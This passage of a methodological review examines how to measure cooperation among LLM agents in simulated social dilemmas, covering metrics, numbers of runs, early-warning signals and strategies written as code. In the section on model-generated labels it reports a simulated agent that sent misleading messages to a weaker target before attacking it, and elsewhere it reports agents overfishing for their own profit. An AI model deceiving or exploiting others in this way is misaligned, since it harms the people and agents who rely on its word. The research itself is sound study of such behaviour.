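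Survival in this simulation also depends heavily on how much a model writes. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion phase, agents coordinated worse. Under individual goals, they chose the same question as another agent 21 times per run, up from 13. But they also saved tokens and generally lasted longer, so survival alone would suggest that discussion was harmful.

One remedy is to set the difficulty close to the point where groups begin to fail. Gupta and colleagues tried a range of growth rates and fines with simple rule-based agents to find settings where behaviour made a difference. Their harsh setting was still too hard for most of the language models, so calibration with simple agents doesn't fully carry over. Another approach is to test each model at many levels of scarcity, as an extension of Rehm's three-lake experiment. Without laws, 72.5 per cent of runs at the plentiful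 lake reached the last round with at least one agent still active, compared with 20 per cent at each of the two scarcer lakes. With more levels in between, an experimenter could report how much scarcity each model withstands before half its runs fail, which would separate models that all pass or all fail at a single setting.

Researchers can also disturb a group that is doing well. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and average survival from 9.3 to 6.6 months. Each condition had 15 runs, so the drop in survival rate is a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance. Equality fell more, from 94 to 72 out of 100, so the newcomer took a bigger share even where the group survived. In one successful run, it overfished in its first month, heard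 the others' objections and then cut its catch.

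## Metrics and the number of runs

The choice of metric determines which failures a benchmark can detect, and the number of runs determines whether an experimenter can tell a failure from bad luck. These experiments use six main kinds of metric:

| Metric | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Share of choices that are cooperative, or average share given | A group can cooperate often and still miss a threshold |
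| Final holdings | Units per agent at the end | Compounding turns small differences into huge ones |
| Welfare efficiency | Total payoff, rescaled from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best) | The same score can mean different behaviour in different games |
| Survival time | Rounds until collapse | All groups that reach the last round score the same |
| Equality | How evenly agents share the payoff | A group whose members all fail together scores well |
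| Content of strategies | Opening gifts, punishments and limits in the text | Some clauses never take effect |

Two metrics can rank the same runs differently. In GovSim, Llama-3-8B's agents exhausted the shared resource in the first month of every run, while Claude 3 Opus's agents made it last 6.9 months on average. Yet Piatti and colleagues report slightly lower over-usage for Llama-3-8B (20 per cent) than for Claude 3 Opus (21 per cent). Over-usage measures only how often agents exceed the sustainable level, so taking nearly everything raises it no more than taking one ton too many.

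Welfare efficiency makes games with different payoffs easier to compare, but a score of 0 doesn't always mean that nobody cooperated. It does in the public goods game of Willis and colleagues. In their collective risk dilemma with 64 agents, a group scores 0 when 31 agents contribute, one short of the threshold. This is the worst outcome because the contributors give up their units for nothing. A group with no contributors scores 0.24, a group in which everyone contributes scores 0.75, and only a group with exactly 32 contributors scores 1.

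Final holdings are the hardest metric to average. Suppose five runs of the donor game settle on giving 40, 40, 50, 50 and 75 per cent, and the groups finish with 172, 172, 394, 394 and about 3,480 units per agent. The mean is about 920, and three quarters of it comes from the last run. A group would earn about that much by giving 60 per cent, although four of the five runs gave half or less. The median is 394. Averaging the logarithms and converting back produces about 440, close to what a group would earn by giving 51 per cent, the average share across the five runs.

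Vallinder and Hughes compare their models by mean holdings, but they also chart every run separately, which shows that two Claude runs failed. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends reporting the median alongside the mean when results are skewed. Krishnamachari also advises choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the others whether or not they look good. The share given in each generation is a sensible primary metric for a test of erosion because it doesn't compound.

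### A run is one observation

The 12 agents in a donor game respond to one another's gifts, and later generations inherit strategies from the same survivors, so their results are not independent. Five runs with 12 agents each therefore provide five independent observations, not 60. Counting them as 60 is a mistake known as pseudoreplication. In Krishnamachari's example, a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run has observed one experiment a million times. The simplest remedy is to summarise each run by one number and compare those numbers.

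Pseudoreplication, here treating agents from the same run as independent observations, makes results look far more certain than they are. Suppose an experiment has five runs of 12 agents each. If all agents in a run behaved identically, counting 60 observations instead of five would understate the standard error by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. If the correlation between agents in the same run were 0.5, the 60 agents would provide as much information as 60/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about nine, independent ones.

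Agents' choices in a run can depend heavily on what the first few agents happened to do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents choose songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some populations, or "worlds", agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the other 690 better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for all 13 models. Because agents in these worlds could influence one another, each world counts as one observation, and each model had only eight worlds for each way of showing the counts.

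Hashemi and colleagues also use differences between runs as a metric. Their measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds. It was near zero when agents chose independently and rose for every model when agents saw the counts. A similar measure would be useful for cooperation, because a model whose groups sometimes thrive and sometimes collapse poses a different risk from one whose groups are always mediocre, even if their averages match. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which repeats a simulated online forum 30 times, likewise describes variation between runs as a result rather than averaging it away as noise.

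Separate runs may not be independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares 468 runs but uses only three random seeds, the numbers that set a simulation's random choices. Runs with the same seed give agents the same dispositions and opening opinions. The paper therefore presents its tests as evidence that the results are consistent across these particular set-ups, not that they generalise.

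### How many runs are enough

A rare collapse is easy to miss with only a few runs. If 20 per cent of runs collapse, the chance of seeing no collapse in five runs is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

| Share of runs that collapse | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
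| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

Five runs without a collapse are weak evidence that collapse is rare. Even if 45 per cent of runs collapsed, an experimenter would see no collapse in five runs 5 per cent of the time. For 30 runs, a collapse rate of just under 10 per cent gives the same 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

In the donor-game study, two of Claude's five runs failed, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is 5 to 85 per cent. The two that failed had the lowest starting donations, which would happen by chance one time in ten. That is the lowest probability possible with two failures in five runs, so the study could not have provided convincing evidence of a threshold in starting donations. If four out of ten runs had failed, and those four had the lowest starting donations, the probability would be 1 in 210. The evidence that GPT-4o's holdings decline is stronger,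 because they fell in all five runs, which would happen only one time in 32 if rises and falls were equally likely.

Small numbers of runs also limit comparisons between conditions. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compares ways of governing simulated agents, with five runs of each. On several metrics, every run under one form of governance scored higher than every run under another. A rank test, which uses only the order of the results, gives this outcome a p-value of 0.0079, the lowest possible with five runs each. The difference was not significant after correction for 15 comparisons. With three runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value on the same test is 0.1, so the result can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the effect. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) has only three runs per model in each condition, although each run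 lasts 200 rounds.

Detecting a difference of δ between the averages of two conditions, with an 80 per cent chance of success at the 0.05 significance level, takes about 15.7(σ/δ)² runs per condition, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a typical σ of 1.5 percentage points for tests of single agents, so it recommends 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point.

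Groups can vary more. In the five Claude runs, for example, average first-generation donations had a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, detecting a 4-point difference between two models would take about 17 runs of each, and a 2-point difference would take 68. At the price Vallinder and Hughes paid, 17 full Claude runs would cost $174 and 68 would cost $694. Comparing final holdings would take even more runs, because holdings varied widely in later generations.

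Krishnamachari suggests a minimum of ten runs and considers 30 comfortable. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) uses ten by default and five for some secondary experiments. Matching the conditions, for instance by starting both from the same opening strategies, can reduce the number of runs needed. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) calculates that 16 matched configurations are enough to detect the weakest effect it studies. An experimenter can also keep adding runs until the estimate is precise enough. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) needed 20 simulations for a confidence interval no wider than 0.1, because its outcomes barely varied.

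### Testing for erosion

A simple way to test for erosion is to fit a line to the average share given in each generation of a run and record its slope in percentage points per generation. Half the agents in each generation carry over into the next, so the ten generations in a run are not independent observations. Each run therefore counts as one data point, and a rank test on the slopes can show whether they tend to be negative.

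Mutation bias alone can produce negative slopes, so the experimenter should also compare the measured slopes with those from a neutral condition. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish that there is none. To claim that cooperation is stable, the experimenter should decide in advance how much decline is tolerable, say half a point per generation, and then show that the slope's confidence interval excludes any steeper decline.

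Testing many metrics makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* reports 12 tests and corrects them with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. The rise in accuracy in its neutral condition had an uncorrected p-value of 0.039, the third largest of the 12, so the method multiplied it by three, to 0.117. A single primary metric chosen beforehand would have needed no correction.

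A fitted slope also does not distinguish slow decline from sudden collapse. If a group gives 50 per cent for nine generations and 5 per cent in the tenth, its slope is about −2.5 points per generation. A group that declines evenly from 50 to 28 per cent over the same ten generations has the same slope. Reporting the largest drop between consecutive generations distinguishes the two groups, because that drop is 45 points in the first and about 2.5 in the second.

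Averaging over runs can hide crashes too. Suppose five groups each give 50 per cent until they crash to zero, one each in generations 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The average falls by 10 points every second generation, which looks like a gradual decline even though no group declined gradually. The distinction matters for the donor game, where GPT-4o's holdings declined in every run while several Gemini runs improved and then crashed. To measure crashes, the experimenter can record the generation in which giving first falls below half its starting level, and count runs where it never falls that far as lasting at least ten generations.

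### Early-warning signals

Researchers who study tipping points in the climate and in ecosystems have looked for signs that a crash is approaching. Their best-known sign is critical slowing down, which means that a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the simplest model:

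yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + eₙ

Here yₙ is how far the system is from its normal level at step n, and eₙ is random noise. The coefficient φ is approximately the correlation between successive deviations, and it approaches 1 as recovery slows. A deviation takes one step to halve if φ is 0.5, but about 14 steps if φ is 0.95.

This method works only if the system approaches the tipping point slowly and steadily, disturbances are small, and there are enough data. A donor game with 12 agents probably doesn't meet these conditions. Replacing half the agents at once is a large disturbance, and Du Plessis and colleagues note that large disturbances can tip a system that isn't near a tipping point. A run also has only ten generations, and with ten data points, an estimate of φ near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.27.

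In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in populations of LLM agents. The agents, which run on GPT-4o, work in three shared factories and use about one unit of resources a day. The program removes any agent that runs out. Agents can give resources away, attack one another or bring new agents into the population. Large populations tended to settle at a stable size, while those below a critical size tended to collapse. A smaller gap between the stable and critical sizes makes a population more fragile.

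They then told about half the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence, and measured how this changed the gap and the correlation between deviations on successive days:

| Value that agents reject | Gap between stable and critical size | Day-to-day correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 agents | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 agents | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 agents | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 agents | 0.958 |

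The correlation is higher when the gap is smaller, as the theory predicts. But both measures come from the same set of simulations, so neither is independent evidence for the other. The correlations are based on 5,320 pairs of days per condition, many from the same runs. A correlation of 0.985 implies that a deviation takes about 46 days to halve, and 0.993 implies about 99 days. The simulations lasted at most 100 days, which is hardly long enough to show recovery at these speeds.

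Zhang and colleagues compared conditions but did not try to predict which populations would collapse. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a warning without a deadline, because a prediction of eventual collapse can never be wrong. A usable warning for the donor game might be that giving will halve within three generations. The experimenter would then count both missed collapses and false alarms. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) gives reason for caution, because it reports that this approach failed for honey bee colonies.

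### Measuring emergence with information theory

Some researchers want a stricter test of whether a group's behaviour is emergent at all. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose one based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They divide the information that two agents' actions, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

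I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails at random, and the outcome is whether they match. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it, so all the information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas count a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

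The full calculation is intractable for six or more agents, so they also describe a simpler score:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is a property of the whole group, such as average giving, and Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k. A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the separate predictions from each agent's behaviour combined.

This score can miss erosion of cooperation. If 12 agents always act alike, each agent's behaviour predicts the group's future as well as the group average does. The sum is then 12 times the first term, and the score is negative. A population whose agents copy one another until they all defect could therefore fail the test, even though the decline arises from interaction and nobody instructed them to defect. The score is better at detecting whether agents play complementary roles.

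Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for such roles in groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. Riedl found synergy with every version of the prompt, but the agents complemented one another in pursuit of the goal only when each was given a personality and told to think about what the others might do. Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when their members both differed from one another and were aligned on the target.

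These measures need careful controls because small samples inflate them. Riedl compares each result with shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks the coordination between them. Riedl then combines the p-values from independent groups. In a donor game, each agent donates only six times, so such an analysis would have very little data.

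### Labels from a language model

Some behaviour, such as deception, is hard to count with an ordinary program. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 read three-day sections of their simulation logs and count seven kinds of behaviour, including cooperation, betrayal and deception. They checked 30 random sections by hand and found no errors, but by the same calculation as for rare collapses, nearly 10 per cent of sections could still have errors. They warn that GPT-5 may share biases with the agents, and they use its counts to compare conditions, not as proof of what any agent intended.

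The simulation's log of every gift and attack allows a stronger check. An experimenter can test whether sections with many cooperation labels also contain many gifts, and whether a reported betrayal matches an attack on a former partner. Zhang and colleagues base their social support score on the number of cooperation labels minus the number of betrayal labels. Calculating a second version from gifts and attacks alone would show how much the result depends on GPT-5's judgement.

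Identifying deception takes more interpretation, but an experimenter can check a deception label by using the logs to compare the agent's private reasoning with its messages and later actions. In one case, an agent identified a weaker target and sent it misleading messages before attacking. The experimenter should also check sections of the logs where the labelling model found no deception, to find cases it missed.

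## Strategies as code and payoff tables: simulating thousands of generations

Long simulations are expensive mainly because every agent queries its base model for every decision. Researchers can avoid most of these queries by asking a model for a complete strategy once, turning it into a computer program and letting the program play. They can also measure each model's average payoff against every other model, then use the table of averages to calculate which models would spread.

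### One request per strategy

In Willis and colleagues' benchmark, models write strategies as code. A model reads the rules of the public goods game, the collective risk dilemma or the common pool resource game. It also reads that players are anonymous, cannot communicate and see only how many opponents cooperated in each round. It must then write a strategy with an attitude that is either Collective (altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial) or Selfish (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish). The researchers leave these words undefined, as a user giving a quick instruction probably would.

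The model first describes its strategy in ordinary language, then writes it as a Python function that takes the record of play and returns "cooperate" or "defect". If the code fails a test, the model rewrites it from the same description. Willis and colleagues do not correct faulty logic, because they want to measure what the model produces.

The first version, from February 2026, covered six models. The current version covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. It has 512 strategies for each combination of model, game and attitude, or 9,216 in total.

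Running strategies as code is far cheaper than calling a model for every decision. In the largest simulations, 512 agents each play four games per generation. With 20 rounds per game, that makes 40,960 decisions per generation, and 8.2 billion over 100 runs of 2,000 generations. At the price per call of the cheapest model in the donor-game study, calling a model for each decision would cost about $490,000 for one game and one group size. Willis and colleagues generated all their strategies in one to two days, and a server with 32 processors then finished each type of analysis in a few hours.

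### What the strategies do

Willis and colleagues check that the attitudes affect behaviour by testing every strategy against all possible opponent histories in a four-player game of seven rounds. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible histories by the last round. A strategy's responses to all the histories make up its behavioural fingerprint. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated on average.

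| Base model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

All three models follow the instruction, but in different ways. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies behave most like a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's are closer to a rule that needs only one of them to have cooperated.

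In the earlier rounds of the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperate far more than those of the other two models. The averages obscure this difference because most of the possible histories belong to the last round, when Selfish strategies almost always defect.

In the common pool game, all three models wrote strategies for the word "collective" that were closer to their Selfish strategies than to those they wrote for the other three cooperative words. A benchmark that used only "collective" would have made the models look less steerable than they are.

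### Groups that run on one model

Willis and colleagues next mix Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model and have them play in groups, which range from 4 to 256 in the first version. In the public goods game, welfare efficiency stays good in groups of Gemini strategies even if every strategy is Selfish. With Claude and GPT, welfare collapses when the share of Collective strategies falls to around 40 per cent, and all-Selfish GPT groups earn nearly the minimum.

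The published code shows how abrupt such a collapse can be. GPT's most typical Collective strategy cooperates in the first round, and after that only if at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. Its most typical Selfish strategy defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it starts cooperating after two consecutive rounds in which at least half its opponents cooperated, but defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half did.

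Suppose 32 copies of a Collective strategy and 32 copies of a Selfish one play a public goods game of 20 rounds. In the first two rounds, only the 32 Collective agents cooperate, which is just enough for them to continue cooperating. From the third round, all 64 agents cooperate until the Selfish agents defect in the last round. The group's welfare efficiency is 0.93. If one Collective agent becomes Selfish, only 31 agents cooperate in the first round, everyone defects from the second round on, and welfare efficiency is 0.02. Real groups contain many different strategies with different thresholds, so their welfare falls less abruptly.

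In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of four do well with any mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective population reaches a welfare efficiency of only 50 per cent. In the first version's collective risk dilemma, groups of 16 or more running on GPT-5 Mini did extremely badly. Some of the model's strategies assumed that players would take turns cooperating, for example even-numbered players in even rounds, although the prompt ruled out prior coordination. When the other players didn't follow this rota, the strategies defected to punish them.

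According to the abstract of that first version, more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The evidence is mixed. In the common pool game, mostly Selfish groups did better with the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B than with Claude, Gemini or GPT. But Mistral's strategies hardly changed with the instruction, so its "Selfish" agents weren't especially selfish. Llama and Mistral also failed to turn some of their descriptions into working code, which probably left them with simpler strategies. In the public goods game, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was the most robust of the six.

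### Users who switch to whatever works

The last part of the benchmark models 512 users who choose an assistant and tell it how to behave. Each user has a model and an attitude, initially spread evenly over the six combinations, and gets a random strategy from the matching set. Every generation then has four steps:

1. The users' strategies play several games in groups of fixed size.
2. Each user looks at one other user, picked at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude.
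3. Each user's model and attitude each have a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random.
4. Users whose model or attitude has changed draw a new strategy from the matching set.

The chance that user i copies user j is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' normalised payoffs and β is the strength of selection, which Willis and colleagues set to 1. If j earned one unit more than i, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. It is 50 per cent if they earned the same and 27 per cent if j earned one unit less. Users therefore sometimes copy a worse choice, as people do. With β = 4, the same one-unit advantage gives a 98 per cent chance of copying. With β = 0, success makes no difference and the simulation becomes a neutral condition.

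Because these random changes involve no rewriting, mutation bias can't build up over the generations.

Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100 generations.

| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
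| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

On collective risk, groups of 64 score 23 per cent, but they would score 24 per cent if nobody ever contributed, so cooperation has achieved nothing. Groups of four score 57 per cent, compared with 14 per cent without contributions, so they often avert the disaster.

In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with the Selfish attitude reached more than 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk dilemma. In the common pool game, Claude's Selfish strategies led with only 38 per cent.

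Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with the selection strength, β, set to 0.25 and 4, and groups of 64 still did much worse than groups of four in every game. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users, but it didn't always reduce welfare. In the common pool game with groups of four, β = 4 left only 12 per cent of users with a Collective attitude, yet welfare efficiency rose to 94 per cent. Gemini's Selfish strategies, which manage the stock well in small groups, made up 87 per cent of the population. An experimenter who counted only users' attitudes would have reported a severe loss of cooperation.

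### Why group size matters so much

In the public goods game, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.50 units per round in a group of four, but by 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to selection between groups. When groups are small, some consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and if these groups earn much more than others, users copy their members. If 40 per cent of users are Collective, the chance that all of an agent's partners are Collective is 6.4 per cent in a group of four and practically zero in a group of 64.

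Small groups can favour cooperation because many Collective strategies are conditional. They stop contributing soon after others defect, so they gain a lot in a good group and lose little in a bad one. If agents contributed unconditionally, lucky groups wouldn't be enough to favour cooperation. Contributors and defectors would meet the same mix of partners on average, so defectors would still earn half a unit more per round in groups of four.

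A simple case shows the size of this effect. Suppose some agents follow the rule closest to Gemini's Collective strategies, which is to cooperate in the first round and then only if everyone else cooperated in the previous round. All other agents always defect. If all four members of a group follow the rule, each earns 40 units over 20 rounds, while a defector in their midst would have earned 21.5. If any partner defects, an agent that follows the rule earns only half a unit less than a defector would in its place. With x as the share of agents that follow the rule, their average advantage over defectors is

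19x³ − 0.5

This is positive if x is above 30 per cent. For groups of 64, the same calculation gives 19x⁶³ − 0.97, so the rule spreads only if more than 95 per cent of the population already follows it. More tolerant rules would survive at lower shares, but defectors could exploit them for longer.

This explanation also fits another check by Willis and colleagues. Raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 made a user's payoff depend less on one lucky group, but the results hardly changed. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) vary group size systematically in a coordination game because, they say, earlier work mostly compared one agent with a group of fixed size.

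### From a payoff table to a population

In a two-player game, a small table can replace most of the simulation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had earlier asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and each round paid 3 units to both players for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector and 0 to its victim. With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned these averages per round:

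| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Replicator dynamics is an equation that turns such a table into a forecast. In one common form, with xᵢ as the current share of strategy i and uᵢ as its average payoff in the current population, the next share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ·exp(ηuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ·exp(ηuⱼ)

where η sets the speed of change. If half the population is cooperative, cooperative agents earn 2.28 on average and aggressive ones 1.95. With η = 0.1, the cooperative share rises from 50 to 50.8 per cent in one step and eventually approaches 100 per cent. But at a starting share below 22 per cent, cooperative agents meet too few of their own kind, earn less than aggressive agents and die out. Thousands of such steps take a computer a fraction of a second.

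The equation assumes a very large population, and small populations can behave differently. Willis and colleagues simulated 12 agents with a Moran process. At each step, every agent plays all the others, the program picks one to copy with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a random agent. This repeats until all 12 have the same attitude.

In one condition, eight agents started out aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. ChatGPT-4o's neutral strategies behave almost exactly like its cooperative ones, so effectively a third of the population was cooperative. The equation predicts that this is enough for cooperation to spread. But agents don't play against themselves, so each of these four has eight aggressive opponents and only three cooperative ones. Aggressive and cooperative agents then both earn about 1.94, and chance determines which attitude takes over.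 The aggressive attitude took over in 66 per cent of 100 runs, close to its starting share of 67 per cent.

When each attitude started with four agents, the aggressive one would have taken over in a third of runs by chance alone. It took over in only 4 to 19 per cent, depending on the model and prompt, which indicates a bias towards cooperation. This bias weakened when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped by error, and aggressive takeovers rose to between 15 and 37 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make deliberate defections harder to recognise, so aggressive strategies can defect more without being punished.

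### Newer Western and Chinese models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each condition 500 times. When the attitudes started with equal shares and there were no errors, cooperative takeovers were the most common result for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and aggressive takeovers ranged from 2 to 27 per cent. When 67 per cent of the agents started out aggressive and there were errors, aggressive takeovers ranged from 52 per cent to 77 per cent, the
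highest figure being for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the aggressive attitude started with such a large share, even 77 per cent is only a moderate advantage.

In this extension, each company's model coded its own strategies, so a model that codes badly might look more or less cooperative than it is. In a follow-up, *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) therefore had GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of four Chinese models. Generating 1,800 strategies cost $39.90. With the simplest prompt and an even start, the aggressive attitude took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 in between. The average was 5 per cent for both Chinese and Western models, so the results depended more on the company than on the country.

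Extreme aggression can fail when other strategies retaliate. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated with anyone, so the cooperative strategies responded by defecting. The aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as the cooperative ones.

Cooperation was the most common winner in only 6 of the 12 Chinese combinations, but the count rose to 9 when a different model wrote the code. The count is unstable because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that many of their contests are near-ties. The share of aggressive takeovers is a more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on telling cooperative strategies from neutral ones.

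Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this lasting cooperative bias appears to conflict with the poor results in the larger benchmark. Group size is a plausible explanation. An agent in a two-player repeated game can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, but withdrawing cooperation in an anonymous group of 64 also hurts those who cooperated. The two benchmarks also differ in their games, prompts and selection rules, so a firm answer would require an experiment that changes only the number of players.

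### CoopEval: changing the rules instead of the models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues built a payoff table from over 50,000 decisions made by the models themselves, rather than from strategies written as code, and then applied replicator dynamics to the table. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played each of four social dilemmas three times.

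As mentioned earlier, the models mostly defected in a single game. GPT-4o was a partial exception and cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four kinds of rules that can make cooperation worthwhile:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players get new partners each round and see those partners' recent games. In a fuller version, they also see the records of their partners' past partners.
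- With mediation, players can let a mediator act for them. A good mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects if someone doesn't.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, such as compensation for anyone who cooperates.

Under the last two rules, each model proposes a mediator or contract, and the players vote on which to use.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where universal defection scores 0 per cent and universal cooperation 100. The last column gives the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

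| Rule | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these rules except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation that holds up at every stage of the game, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. In practice, their results differed widely, and contracts did best from the start, partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Selection then made cooperation more common under repetition, mediation and contracts because models that cooperated badly earned less. In the public goods game with repetition, the score rose from 33 to 99 per cent.

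Reputation did worst, and its score varied from 4 per cent in one game to 67 per cent in another. Many models started by defecting, and most then defected against anyone who had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Results got worse with more information, whereas Claude's populations in the donor game had done better with longer records. Gossip had also worked well in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, so a plain verdict on a partner may be easier for models to use than a record of its games.

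The entries for reputation are missing because a payoff table needs a fixed average for each pairing, and under reputation, what two models earn together depends on whom they met before. *CoopEval* therefore can't show whether selection would restore or eliminate cooperation based on reputation. This gap matters because reputation is the rule closest to the donor game.

Tables also become impractical for large groups. Six models can form 21 pairs and 56 groups of three, but more than 11 million groups of 64. Strategies written as code avoid this problem because a program can play in any group.

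Replicator dynamics also cannot add models that are not in the table, although a model that has almost disappeared can recover if conditions change. If someone later released a model that exploits cooperators more skilfully, the forecast of near-perfect cooperation would no longer hold.

### Strategies in three languages

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* keeps strategies in ordinary language and lets them mutate. Its 50 GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma over 100 generations, ten times the number of generations in the donor-game study. The strategies are in English, French or Hindi, and networks of different shapes determine who plays whom.

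Cooperation persisted in every language and network. It was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many partners and most have few, and it fluctuated widely when every agent played every other or when all agents were connected only through a central one. French populations were the most volatile, Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. A neutral condition in each language would help to show whether the drift in Hindi came from selection or from the way GPT-4o rewrites Hindi text.

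### What fixed strategies leave out

An agent that follows a program can react to others, but only in ways the model wrote into the program beforehand. It can't revise a plan that is failing. The rota strategies, for example, kept punishing everyone for breaking an agreement that didn't exist, whereas a model that saw the record of play might have corrected the mistake. Fixed strategies also can't hold discussions, which reduced overuse in GovSim, or propose new rules, as agents did in the fishing village and at the shrinking lake. A surrogate fitted to an agent's recorded decisions also takes little compute to run, but it too can only repeat patterns it has already learned.

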